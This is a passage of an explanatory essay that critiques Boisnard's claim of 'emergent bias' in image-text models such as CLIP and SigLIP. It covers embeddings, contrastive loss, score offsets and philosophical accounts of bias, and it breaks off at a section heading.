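# Statistical, Normative and Emergent Bias in Machine Learning: Can Biases Inside Learned Representations Be Detected or Corrected?

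## What are statistical, normative and emergent bias?

In machine learning, "bias" usually means that a system works less well for some groups than for others, or treats them unfairly. For example, a face-recognition program might make more mistakes on darker skin, or a hiring program might mark women down. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people also use the word as shorthand for problems at every stage of a system's life, from framing the task to using the system. Researchers often use two narrower meanings. Statistical bias is a measurable deviation from a reference distribution, such as a shortage of women in a set of photographs. Normative bias is a deviation from an ethical, legal or political standard that people bring to the system from outside.

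Philippe Boisnard of the University of Paris 8 proposed a third kind, emergent bias, in *Ethology of Latent Spaces* (2026), after comparing how three models that match images with text sort 301 artworks. He argues that this bias forms in the geometry of a model's internal representations without anyone putting it there, that people can find it only after training, and that correcting it requires changing the model's architecture. If he is right, neither an audit of the training data nor a fairness rule would catch it.

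### Embeddings and latent space

A neural network works on numbers, so a model has to turn each word, text or image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, which can also be drawn as an arrow from the origin, in a space called the latent space. In CLIP, the type of model that Boisnard studied, an embedding typically has 512 or 768 numbers.

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their arrows. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *DiffCLIP* (2025), a paper on a variant of CLIP, describes how CLIP scales every embedding to length 1. The sum of the products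 is then already the cosine, so no division is needed.

This arithmetic doesn't involve meaning, so Boisnard distinguishes the mathematical latent space, which contains only vectors and angles, from the semantic latent space, which is an interpretation of it. When two images lie close together, which is a geometrical fact, we can hypothesize that they are alike. Training makes this hypothesis reasonable but doesn't guarantee it, and Boisnard locates bias in the step from the fact to the hypothesis.

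Directions in the space can also have meaning. In word embeddings, the direction from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the direction from "man" to "woman", a pattern Boisnard takes from 2013 work by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues. He uses the same idea to build semantic axes. The investigator chooses two opposite descriptions, embeds both with the model, and scores each image by how much closer it is to one than to the other.

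In two dimensions, let "a cheerful portrait" have the embedding p = (1, 0) and "a stern portrait" the embedding q = (0, 1). An image at (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so its cosine with p is 0.6 and its cosine with q is 0.8. Its score is cos(image, q) − cos(image, p) = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it counts as stern. Another model may place the same image at (0.8, 0.6), which gives a score of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so it counts as cheerful. Rotating the image's embedding by about 16 degrees is enough to change its label.

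The sign can reverse even if the image does not move. Suppose the other model leaves the image at (0.6, 0.8) but places the cheerful description at (0.8, 0.6). The image's cosine with that description rises to 0.96, and the score falls to −0.16. An investigator can therefore infer from a reversed sign that two models differ, but not whether they represent the picture or the words differently.

### How CLIP learns from captions

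Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They gathered 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query. They built the list of queries starting from words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

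The model has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce embeddings in a shared space. For each training batch of N image-text pairs, the program computes the cosine between every image embedding and every text embedding. This gives N² numbers, of which N belong to real pairs and N² − N to mismatched ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch had more than a billion mismatches. The program then adjusts both encoders slightly to raise the cosines of the real pairs and lower those of the mismatches.

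A formula called the loss turns this aim into a single number to minimise. If a photograph's cosine with its own caption is 0.3 and its cosine with the only other caption in the batch is 0.1, the program divides both by a "temperature", which started at 0.07 in CLIP, and gets about 4.29 and 1.43. A softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, gives the right caption a probability of about 0.95. The loss for this photograph is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.06. If the two cosines were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. The program makes the same calculation for each caption against all the images, and averages the results.

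No one tells the model what a picture shows or which other captions would suit it. If a batch holds two photographs of engineers, training pushes each away from the other's caption, even if that caption would fit. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, call the assumption that other images' captions are unrelated "noisy and imperfect". The final geometry is the net result of a vast number of small pulls and pushes, some of them mistaken.

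Once trained, the model can search images. For the query "engineer", it embeds the word and ranks the stored images by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the word's. Classification works the same way, with the category names as queries.

### Data, objective, architecture and weights

Boisnard's claim about correction depends on which part of a model would have to change. The training data are the image-caption pairs. The training objective is the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The architecture is the network's fixed design: its layers, their connections, the number of entries in an embedding, and the method for encoding the positions of words or image patches. The weights are the numbers within that design that training sets. CLIP's basic text encoder has 63 million of them.

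Engineers can vary a model's architecture, training data and objective separately. Radford and colleagues, for example, trained eight CLIP models on the same data with the same objective, but used a ResNet, an older architecture, as the image encoder in five and a Vision Transformer in three.

Zhai and colleagues did the reverse. Their model, SigLIP, replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no classification of whether each image and text belong together. CLIP's loss depends on how much higher the right caption scores than the other captions in the batch, whereas SigLIP's loss is calculated for each pair independently. For comparison, they also trained a version with CLIP's loss on the same dataset. Both versions used transformers, a standard type of network, as encoders. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) lists an image encoder,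 a text encoder and a similarity score as the components of the CLIP architecture, but not the loss. Boisnard nevertheless refers to SigLIP's "pairwise architecture", although the pairwise element is usually called the objective.

A model's gender associations can shrink a great deal while its architecture stays the same. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) kept SigLIP's architecture in *SigLIP 2* so that users could swap in the new weights and a new tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units). They filtered the data to reduce gender imbalances, included more languages, and added further terms to the loss. They then measured how strongly the model links random objects, such as cars, with one gender. One size of the old SigLIP linked more than 85.5 per cent of the images with "men", about 35.5 points from an even split. The new model of the same size was 7.3 points away. The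 comparison does not isolate the cause, since data and objective changed together, and Boisnard himself considers gender associations fairly easy to trace to data.

### The three kinds in one example

Suppose a company builds an image search, and a user types "engineer".

Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and a reference population. If men are 80 per cent of working engineers but 90 per cent of the people in training photographs with "engineer" in the caption, the data overstate men's share by ten percentage points. The gap is forty points if the reference is the general population, where men are about half, so the size of a statistical bias depends on the reference. Real datasets show large deviations. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) reports that about 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used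 image dataset, came from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. A classifier trained on ImageNet recognised categories such as "bridegroom" less well in photographs from India or Pakistan than in Western ones.

Even when a dataset matches the reference population exactly, it may contain too few examples of a small group for the model to learn well. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a group that makes up 5 per cent of both the population and the data. They also describe two engineers whose experiences show that calling data "biased" does not identify the cause of a problem or how to fix it. One engineer finds that a smile detector misses women's smiles more often, and reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. The other finds that a program for rating job candidates marks women down. Adding more women to the data does not help, because the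 fault lies in the human ratings from which the program learns.

Judging whether results show normative bias requires a standard as well as a count. In 2018 women ran 5 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that number. Results with 5 per cent women would match the facts but could still breach a standard of equal treatment. Google chose to show more women. There are several such standards, and the same results can meet one and fail another. Suppose the company's collection holds photographs of 900 male and 100 female engineers, and a search returns 450 of the men and 50 of the women. Half of each group appears, which satisfies equality of opportunity, the rule that items deserving selection should have the same chance of being selected whichever group they belong to. The same results fail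 a rule that requires as many women as men.

Emergent bias could remain even if the company fixed both problems, so that the share of men equalled the reference and the results obeyed the chosen rule. The embedding of "engineer" might still lie closer to portraits with stern faces than to portraits with smiling ones, although the captions use the word equally often for both. Nobody designed this link, and counting the captions would not reveal it. There is also no correct figure for how stern an engineer should look, and no rule that the link breaks. Whether such a pattern should be called bias at all is a separate philosophical dispute. Boisnard defines emergent bias as an effect "neither intentionally encoded nor directly traceable to statistical distributions", which arises from the entanglement of vectors as the latent space forms. Since neither a fair distribution nor an agreed norm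 is available, he proposes to detect it by cross-model comparison, which means giving several models the same images and looking for where they differ.

The word "directly" matters because a model could link stern faces to "engineer" through a third term. For example, captions of stern portraits and captions about engineers might both often contain "serious". Counting how often "engineer" appears with a stern face would miss this connection, but counting how often each appears with "serious" would find it. The link would then have an ordinary origin in the data that nobody had yet traced.

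### Two older meanings of "emergent"

The phrase "emergent bias" was thirty years old when Boisnard used it. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into pre-existing bias, which comes from social institutions and practices; technical bias, which comes from technical constraints; and emergent bias, which arises in the context of use. For example, a museum might build the engineer search for visitors who want to browse old photographs, and years later a recruitment agency might use it to choose faces for job advertisements. A page full of men would then do harm that it did not do in the museum, even though the model's weights had not changed. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) applies the 1996 sense to machine learning and concludes that designers must study how people use the system, because statistics on a dataset will not show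 the problem. Boisnard's emergent bias, by contrast, exists as soon as training ends, before anyone has used the model.

His term "emergent" comes from the philosophy of emergence, which studies wholes that depend on their parts yet seem to follow patterns of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* uses the example of a tornado, which consists only of air, dust and debris but can be understood fairly well without particle physics. Philosophers distinguish strong from weak emergence. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if no one could deduce it from the lower-level facts even in principle, and weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the lower-level principles. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence, and he lists neural networks among the standard examples of weak emergence.

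Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defines the weak form more strictly. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's small-scale rules and outside conditions, but only by simulation. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. These rules determine everything that happens on the grid, yet Bedau knows of no way to find out whether a certain five-cell pattern will grow forever except to run the game.

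Boisnard claims only weak emergence. He writes that these biases are in principle contained in the weights and the training distributions, but that the combinations are too complex to analyze directly. He calls weak emergence "epistemic", meaning that it depends on what people can work out. Bedau rejects that reading of his own definition. He argues that even a being with unlimited computing speed would have to simulate the system, so weak emergence does not depend on human ignorance.

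This difference matters in a neural network. Under Bedau's definition, the small-scale rule would be the training procedure, the outside conditions would be the data and the random starting weights, and the simulation would be the training run. A pattern might be impossible to predict without that run but still be easy to measure afterwards, because a cosine takes a fraction of a second to compute once the weights are available. An emergent pattern is also not necessarily a bias. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that both CLIP and SigLIP show a "modality gap", in which image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space. The gap favours no one, though it was probably unintended, since both training objectives reward matching pairs for being close together.

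### The thesis in four parts

Boisnard's position combines four claims, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

1. Emergent bias is distinct. It is neither a skew in the data nor the breach of a norm. This would be wrong if every case, on closer inspection, turned out to be one of those two under another description.

2. It is untraceable, at least directly, to the distribution of the training data. Experiments that change the data and watch whether the pattern changes can test this. Boisnard did not run any, and he grants that without them, or access to the companies' datasets, he cannot separate the effect of data from that of architecture. His own guesses about causes often point to captions.

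3. People can find it only afterwards, and only by comparing models. That is really two claims. A successful forecast made before training would refute the first, and a method that finds the bias inside a single model would refute the second.

4. Nobody can correct it "without transforming the model's architecture itself". Elsewhere in the same article Boisnard concedes that correction is possible in principle, at a cost beyond present means, so the claim makes most sense as one about practice. It fails if engineers can remove such a bias by retraining the same architecture on other data or with another objective, or by editing a finished model. If "architecture" also covers the loss, as it does in his description of SigLIP, then a cure by means of a new loss would count in his favour, and the claim becomes much harder to refute.

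## What did the study that proposed emergent bias find?

Boisnard gave 301 artworks from the fifteenth to the twentieth century to OpenAI's CLIP Large, SigLIP and OpenCLIP (an open-source version of CLIP trained on LAION, a public dataset of image-text pairs from the web). The models differed sharply in which works they classified as political, and he took this as evidence of biases that nobody had encoded. Some of the differences are real, especially for African masks. But his percentages depend heavily on the cutoff he chose between "political" and "apolitical", and the study can't rule out that the differences come from the training data alone.

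### How the axes and scores work

Boisnard began with simple visual properties and moved on to ideas. One axis runs from "deep shadow" to "bright luminosity", and another from buildings and landscapes to human bodies and faces. The political axis runs from "apolitical neutral" to "political engaged". He then added five axes whose ends are groups of related words. The aesthetic/colonial axis runs from words such as "decorative", "timeless" and "universal" to words such as "colonialism", "exoticism" and "otherness". The other four contrast explicit violence with implicit power, the museum canon with subversion, the ideal body with trauma, and order with domination.

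In OpenAI CLIP, one of the African masks has a cosine similarity of 0.152 with "apolitical neutral" and 0.124 with "political engaged", so its score is 0.124 − 0.152 = −0.028. Boisnard counts only works with a score above zero as politically engaged, so this mask counts as apolitical.

The cosines are low even for CLIP. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) reports that the cosines between photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and their correct labels peak at around 0.25. All fifteen masks in Boisnard's table for OpenAI CLIP have cosines between 0.10 and 0.17 with both descriptions. Neither description fits the masks well, and each mask's label depends on a difference of 0.028 or less between its two cosines.

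### Which works came out as political?

| Model | Training data | Loss | Works scored as politically engaged | Works scored as colonial | Standard deviation of scores, averaged over the axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | OpenAI's private dataset | softmax | 33.3% | 69.6% | 0.024 |
| OpenCLIP | LAION | softmax | 4% | 81.8% | 0.044 |
| SigLIP | WebLI (Google's dataset) | sigmoid | 59.4% | 9.2% | 0.014 |

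OpenAI CLIP gave its highest political scores to works by Kirchner, Kosuth, Otto Dix and the photographer Larry Clark. Boisnard concludes that this model links politics with the avant-garde as museums and critics present it. OpenCLIP gave its highest scores to nudes by Schiele and photographs by Clark, and he sees in this a link between politics and the transgressive body. SigLIP ranked African masks first, second, fourth and ninth. Boisnard connects this to a colonial habit of treating non-Western art as political or ethnic and Western art as universal.

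The largest gap between models, 72.6 percentage points, was on the aesthetic/colonial axis. Results were rarely similar across models, but on the order/domination axis all three placed about 70 to 77 per cent of the works on the side of order. Their scores for individual pictures still differed. Vermeer's *The Music Lesson* scored +0.026 in SigLIP, towards domination, but −0.066 in OpenAI CLIP and −0.083 in OpenCLIP.

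### From disagreement to emergent bias

Boisnard has neither a fair distribution nor an agreed norm to measure against, so he relies on the disagreement between the models. They classify the same works in radically different ways. He infers that each model has its own "regime of salience", a tendency to emphasize some features of images, and that neither the designers' intentions nor the raw statistics of the datasets can explain it.

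This inference holds only if the models arrange the works differently, and don't just draw the line in different places. Something other than the training data must also cause at least part of that difference. The percentages don't establish either condition.

### Why the cut at zero matters

Here are invented scores for five works in three models. Model B's scores are Model A's scores plus 0.035.

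| Work | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | +0.010 | +0.045 | −0.025 |
| Battle scene | −0.010 | +0.025 | +0.005 |
| Portrait | −0.030 | +0.005 | +0.045 |
| Still life | −0.040 | −0.005 | +0.025 |
| Landscape | −0.060 | −0.025 | −0.005 |
| Share above zero | 20% | 60% | 60% |

Model A classifies one in five works as political and Model B classifies three in five, but both rank the works in exactly the same order. Model C classifies the same share as political as Model B does, but ranks the works in a very different order.

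A rank correlation would show this. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and computes 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a work's two ranks and n is the number of works. It equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Models A and B have a correlation of 1. For B and C, the squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Boisnard reports the political results mainly as percentages and lists of the ten highest and ten lowest works, so it is unclear how closely the full rankings agree.

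His lists show that the models' scores lie in different ranges. OpenCLIP's run from −0.146 to +0.019, OpenAI CLIP's from −0.032 to +0.027, and SigLIP's from −0.039 to +0.052. The midpoints are about −0.064, −0.002 and +0.006, which puts the models in the same order as their shares of political works. The tenth-lowest work in OpenCLIP scores −0.102, so adding 0.102 to every OpenCLIP score would leave fewer than ten works below zero and raise the political share from 4 per cent to about 97 per cent. Adding some smaller constant would give OpenCLIP the same political share as SigLIP, 59.4 per cent, without changing how it ranks the works.

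The same may hold for the 72.6-point gap between OpenCLIP and SigLIP on the aesthetic/colonial axis. OpenCLIP's scores have a standard deviation of 0.047, and 81.8 per cent of them are above zero. If they are roughly bell-shaped, their average is about +0.043. For SigLIP, 9.2 per cent of scores are above zero. On the same assumption, and using SigLIP's average standard deviation of 0.014, their average is about −0.019. The two averages would then differ by only about 0.06.

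### Where a constant offset can come from

There is a geometrical reason to expect such offsets. Let m be the average embedding of all the images in a collection, and write one image's embedding as m + d, where d is whatever sets it apart from the average. If p and q are the embeddings of the two descriptions, the score is

(m + d)·(q − p) = m·(q − p) + d·(q − p).

The term m·(q − p) is the same for every image, so it shifts all the scores equally, and d·(q − p) determines the ranking. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) derive a similar constant for a search with a single description. They treat each image embedding, before scaling to length 1, as a common centre plus a part specific to the image. After they correct the text embedding, the common centre still adds the same amount to every image's score, so it does not affect the ranking.

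The constant does not vanish in CLIP because the image embeddings are not centered on the origin, so m is not zero. *Mind the Gap* (2022) found an average cosine well above zero and concluded that the embeddings occupy a narrow cone. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) puts the average cosine between items of the same type at around 0.3 for everyday photographs and their captions. The squared length of m equals the average cosine over all pairs of images, so m would be about 0.55 long, more than half the length of an embedding. In the SpLiCE study, the average cosine fell to zero after the researchers subtracted the mean and rescaled the embeddings.

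Moving CLIP's embeddings can change which label it assigns to an image, even though the image stays the same. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) shifted all of CLIP's image embeddings by one vector and all its text embeddings by the opposite vector, to bring the two groups closer together. Before rescaling, this changes the difference between two labels' scores by the same amount for every image. On ten image-classification datasets, CLIP tended to predict the labels favoured by the shift more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 at a fairly strong setting. *Mind the Gap* also reports that making the gap between image and text embeddings too small or too large worsened different measures of denigrating labels on photographs of faces.

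The wording of a description can also bias its score. In *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023) noticed that descriptions containing "person" scored highly on image collections whose categories were not about people. They suspected that words common in the training captions get high scores whatever a picture shows, and that people in the background of test images add to the effect. To correct for this, they subtracted each description's average score over a large reference set, which combined 20,000 images from LAION with the test images. They found only a weak correlation between word frequency and average score (0.09), which the subtraction reduced to −0.03. *CARPRT* (2026) found that subtracting average scores still improves this way of weighting descriptions.

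Boisnard could apply the same remedy by scoring thousands of unrelated images on his political axis. If OpenCLIP's average on those images were also near −0.06, its 4 per cent figure would mostly reflect how the model places the phrases "apolitical neutral" and "political engaged". If the average were near zero, the low scores would be evidence of how OpenCLIP represents art.

An offset still matters in practice, because a museum that used these models with a threshold of zero would get very different catalogues from them. But moving the threshold corrects this, and that takes one subtraction and no change to the model.

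### The African masks

OpenAI CLIP and SigLIP place at least some of the masks differently relative to the rest of the collection. In OpenAI CLIP, all fifteen masks score below zero, between −0.001 and −0.028, while a third of the collection, about a hundred works, scores above zero and so ranks above every mask. In SigLIP, four masks are among the nine most political works. A constant offset can't explain this difference, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the ranking.

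This is the best evidence in the study, but reporting the average rank of all fifteen masks in each model would make it stronger. The models' lists of extreme works also partly agree. Works by Clark and Kirchner are in the top ten of both OpenAI CLIP and OpenCLIP, and paintings by Jean Rustin are in the bottom ten of both OpenCLIP and SigLIP. A rank correlation over the whole collection would show whether the masks are typical.

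*The Music Lesson* may be another case of real disagreement. Its positive score in SigLIP puts it on the domination side, where at most about 30 per cent of the works fall, but it is well on the order side in the other two models.

### Data, loss and architecture

Even a real difference in ranking does not show what caused it. OpenAI CLIP and OpenCLIP learned from different data, and SigLIP differs from both in its data and its pairwise loss. Boisnard infers from this loss that SigLIP forms more local and stable connections than CLIP, but he does not compare models that differ only in their loss.

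Architecture is unlikely to explain the difference between OpenAI CLIP and OpenCLIP. According to *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), the two families have identical architectures and similar training recipes, and the differences in how they improve with scale come largely from the training data. If Boisnard compared models of the same size, the drop from 33.3 per cent to 4 per cent in political works occurred with no change of architecture. This counts against his claim about correction, because if such a pattern is an emergent bias, changing the training data was apparently enough to alter it. In a larger comparison of 131 CLIP models, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, 2025) found that the dataset predicted their biases best, while architecture had minimal impact.

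The two CLIP models aren't independent, either. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to select LAION's image-text pairs. They discarded English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28, and pairs in other languages below 0.26, as measured by a multilingual CLIP. This and earlier filters removed around 90 per cent of some 50 billion candidates. OpenCLIP therefore learned mainly from pairs that an OpenAI model had already scored as good matches, and comparing models can't reveal a bias that they all share.

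An experiment could isolate the effect of the loss function more cleanly by running the 301 artworks through both SigLIP and the softmax version that Zhai and colleagues trained on the same data. In their accuracy tests, the gap between the two losses shrank as the batches grew, but equally accurate models can still place African masks differently.

Boisnard suggests that the masks received these scores because texts accompanying African art in SigLIP's data probably mentioned colonialism, resistance and cultural identity, while texts about Western art covered only style and technique. SigLIP also scored Hopper's *New York Movie* closer to landscape than to the human body, despite the people in it. Boisnard thinks this is probably because WebLI's captions label modern paintings as "expressionism" or "modern art" and don't mention bodies. Someone with access to the captions could check these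 guesses by counting how often such terms appear.

Two of Boisnard's guesses fit together poorly. He attributes the masks' high political scores in SigLIP to captions about colonialism and resistance. He then suggests that SigLIP puts so few works at the colonial end because its data contain too little postcolonial criticism, or because it represents "exoticism" differently. Both guesses could be true, since captions of masks might mention colonialism while captions of other art rarely do. But they show how easy it is to explain either result by guessing what the captions say when the captions are unavailable.

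His reply is that a statistical bias lies in the explicit content of a dataset, whereas an emergent bias comes from the regularities, co-occurrences and exclusions that training combines. However, co-occurrences are also statistical properties of the data. His reply supports the modest claim that simple counts of groups will miss such a bias, but not the stronger claim that the bias can't be reduced to the data.

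Boisnard's claim about architecture is also hard to reconcile with his concession that correction is possible in principle, at a very high cost. If the obstacle is cost, a company might pay to collect new captions and retrain the same network. He did not try to correct any of the three models, so his experiment gives no direct evidence for either statement.

### How reliable are the scores?

Boisnard acknowledges several limits. The collection is large enough to suggest trends but too small for robust generalisation, and his own selection of the works may favour his thesis. He did not measure how far his axes overlap, and several contain similar ideas. For example, "domination" appears at the end of both the colonial axis and the order/domination axis, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Tokas and colleagues found such overlaps, such as between "baldness" and "male",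 common enough in models of this kind that they added a step to separate the directions.

Some of his illustrations come from t-SNE, a technique that reduces a space of hundreds of dimensions to a two-dimensional picture. It keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances. Boisnard describes a "curvature" in SigLIP from Picasso's works towards African masks that does not run the other way, and he cautions that such curvatures are only heuristic. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the asymmetry. Neighbour rankings might, because a mask can be among the closest works to a Picasso even when many other masks are closer to that mask than the Picasso is.

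He also expects that other words for the ends of the axes would give different results. He regards this as further support for his view that closeness in latent space is not the same as similarity of meaning. It also weakens his comparison, because if rewording an axis rearranges the works within one model as much as switching models does, we can learn little about either model from how they differ under a single wording.

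The phrase "apolitical neutral" may be particularly troublesome. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) explain that models like CLIP tend to give almost the same embedding to "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", partly because captions rarely describe what is absent. They studied words such as "no" and "not", so this may not apply to the prefix in "apolitical". If it does, "political" largely cancels out of the axis, leaving the contrast between "neutral" and "engaged".

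Averaging over many wordings would help. Allingham and colleagues report that a CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet rises from 64.2 per cent with category names alone to 66.9 per cent with "A photo of" in front, and to 68.6 per cent with the average of 80 phrasings. Small changes to the surrounding wording may matter less than the choice of key words. When Tokas and colleagues varied only phrases like "a photo of" and "an image of", their method's correlation with reference results on faces stayed between 0.605 and 0.634.

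Boisnard treats the standard deviation of the scores as a measure of stability, and so calls OpenCLIP the most unstable model and SigLIP the most coherent. But a standard deviation measures how much the works' scores differ from one another, not whether a work would score similarly if someone repeated the test with other words. The models' raw cosines are also not on a common scale. SigLIP's loss multiplies each cosine by a learned number and adds another to classify an image and a text as matching or not. Subtracting one score from another cancels the added number but not the multiplier. Dividing each model's scores by their own standard deviation would make the comparison fairer.

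### An audit of the Metropolitan Museum's collection

Singh, Bhatia and Joshi (2026) used similar scores in *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* but drew a much more cautious conclusion. They tested whether CLIP rates art by women lower than art by men. They collected 1,500 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and excluded those without a usable artist's name or image, which left 534 works by men and 209 by women. They inferred gender mostly from first names.

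The researchers tested OpenAI CLIP and an OpenCLIP model with the same architecture. They used three pairs of descriptions to represent high and low value, such as "a museum-quality masterwork" and "an amateur painting". They applied a softmax across these six descriptions and four neutral ones, subtracted the probability of each low-value description from that of its partner, and averaged the three differences.

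Men's works scored slightly higher in both models, but neither difference was statistically significant. The averages were −0.0035 for men and −0.0067 for women in OpenAI CLIP (p = 0.18), and 0.0237 for men and 0.0171 for women in OpenCLIP (p = 0.12). Because a non-significant result does not prove that there is no difference, Singh and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether a difference above a chosen size can be ruled out. The tests ruled out a gap larger than a quarter of a standard deviation, but not one larger than a fifth.

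Singh and colleagues then used a regression to predict the scores from the artist's gender, the medium, the century and the shape of the picture. Together, these explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in either model (R-squared of 0.018 and 0.017). They describe the remaining 98 per cent as close to a "noise floor" and conclude that such scores are too coarse and insensitive to prove a model fair.

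That last step doesn't follow, because unexplained variation is noise only if it changes when someone repeats the measurement. The regression left out what the pictures show and how the artists painted them, and CLIP may respond strongly and consistently to both.

The audit does show how much the average depends on wording. In OpenCLIP, works by men averaged +0.120 on the "masterpiece" pair, −0.051 on the "quality" pair and +0.002 on the "influence" pair. The largest gap between men's and women's works on any pair was about 0.011, roughly a fifteenth of the difference between the "masterpiece" and "quality" averages. Using zero as a threshold would therefore give very different results for the same collection depending on the word pair chosen. OpenCLIP's scores also had a larger standard deviation than OpenAI CLIP's, 0.089 against 0.036 for men's works, which matches Boisnard's finding, although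 the two studies calculate their scores differently.

The sample limits what the audit can show about women's art. The museum's unattributed objects include many textiles and ceramics, and Singh and colleagues point out that cataloguers often recorded women's work anonymously or under a male relative's name. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining works were paintings. Singh and colleagues also compared only group averages across the three wordings. Checking whether the same individual works score highly on all three would test reliability more directly, and Boisnard could run this check on his masks.

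## Can there be a bias without an agreed standard?

Even if OpenAI CLIP and SigLIP place African masks differently wherever the cutoff lies, it would still be unclear whether either model is biased. By Boisnard's own account, there is no correct answer or agreed norm to judge them by. A critic can therefore say that he has found only a difference, which defeats his argument from disagreement between models. The objection doesn't rule out every bias of this sort, because we can sometimes tell that a model treats similar works unequally without knowing how it should classify any of them.

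### The objection that it is mere difference

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) define bias as deviation from a standard and stress that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the figures they cite, women make up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the general population, but whether either is morally biased depends on a moral standard and on why the gap exists. They conclude that calling an algorithm biased, without saying more, is uninformative.

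In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) develop this view with the example of a university that predicts which students will succeed. The same code can be unbiased at one university and biased at another.

On this definition, a bias without a standard is a contradiction, because the model has nothing to deviate from. If one library shelves a book about Picasso's life under "art" and another shelves it under "biography", neither library is biased. The three models may differ only in this way.

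In their 2020 survey of research on language technology, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues similarly asked researchers who report a "bias" to say what harm it does, and to whom. Boisnard presents his third kind of bias as an extension of their work, and his answer for the masks is the colonial habit he sees in SigLIP's scores. If a museum used a model with that habit to search for "timeless beauty", visitors might never see the masks. It is harder to say who is harmed when SigLIP places Vermeer's *The Music Lesson* on the side of domination.

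The harm a sorting rule does may also depend on how it is used. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Stinson also supervised an exam in a room of about 80 students with such surnames, all but one of them Asian. The same rule harmed no one there, because the room had the same desks and lighting as the others.

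### Treating like cases alike

Thomas Kelly's book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) offers the best reply to the objection. Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. In typical cases, he says, this is a standard of symmetry, which requires treating like cases alike in whatever respect matters in the context. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, apply this to AI and define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". They find Danks and London's definition too broad because it would count every crime as a bias, along with an athlete's performance in a failed tryout.

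A symmetry standard doesn't require a true answer. Suppose an examiner gives an essay 70 marks under one name and 60 under another. The ten-mark gap is wrong whatever mark the essay deserves, even if examiners never agree on that mark. In symbols, if s is the scoring rule and x and x′ are alike in every relevant respect, symmetry requires s(x) = s(x′), which doesn't include the correct score.

Waters and Honenberger point out that a perfectly symmetrical system could not describe an uneven world or prefer good outcomes to bad ones, so not every asymmetry is a fault. In their view an asymmetry is unacceptable for one of three reasons: it makes the system less accurate, it distributes something unfairly (including attention and representation as well as money or jobs), or it departs from a valid ideal of reasoning, such as the laws of probability. Boisnard can't appeal to accuracy, because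 he denies that there is a fact for the models to get wrong, so his case has to rest on unfairness or inconsistency.

A test for symmetry also misses some bad treatment. The review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews cites a player's joke that the American football coach Vince Lombardi treated everyone the same, "just like dogs". Such a coach would treat his players badly without being biased. The reviewer then imagines a basketball referee who always blames the attacker for a certain kind of collision, even when the defender caused it, and does so equally often for both teams. Kelly's general definition counts this referee as biased because he departs systematically from the rules, but he seems merely incompetent. Kelly responds to such cases by saying that he is sharpening a loose concept and doesn't aim to match every ordinary use of the word.

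OpenCLIP is similar to the referee. It classifies 96 per cent of the artworks as apolitical, and even if that were a mistake, it would not by itself be unequal treatment.

### Testing the masks against the Picassos

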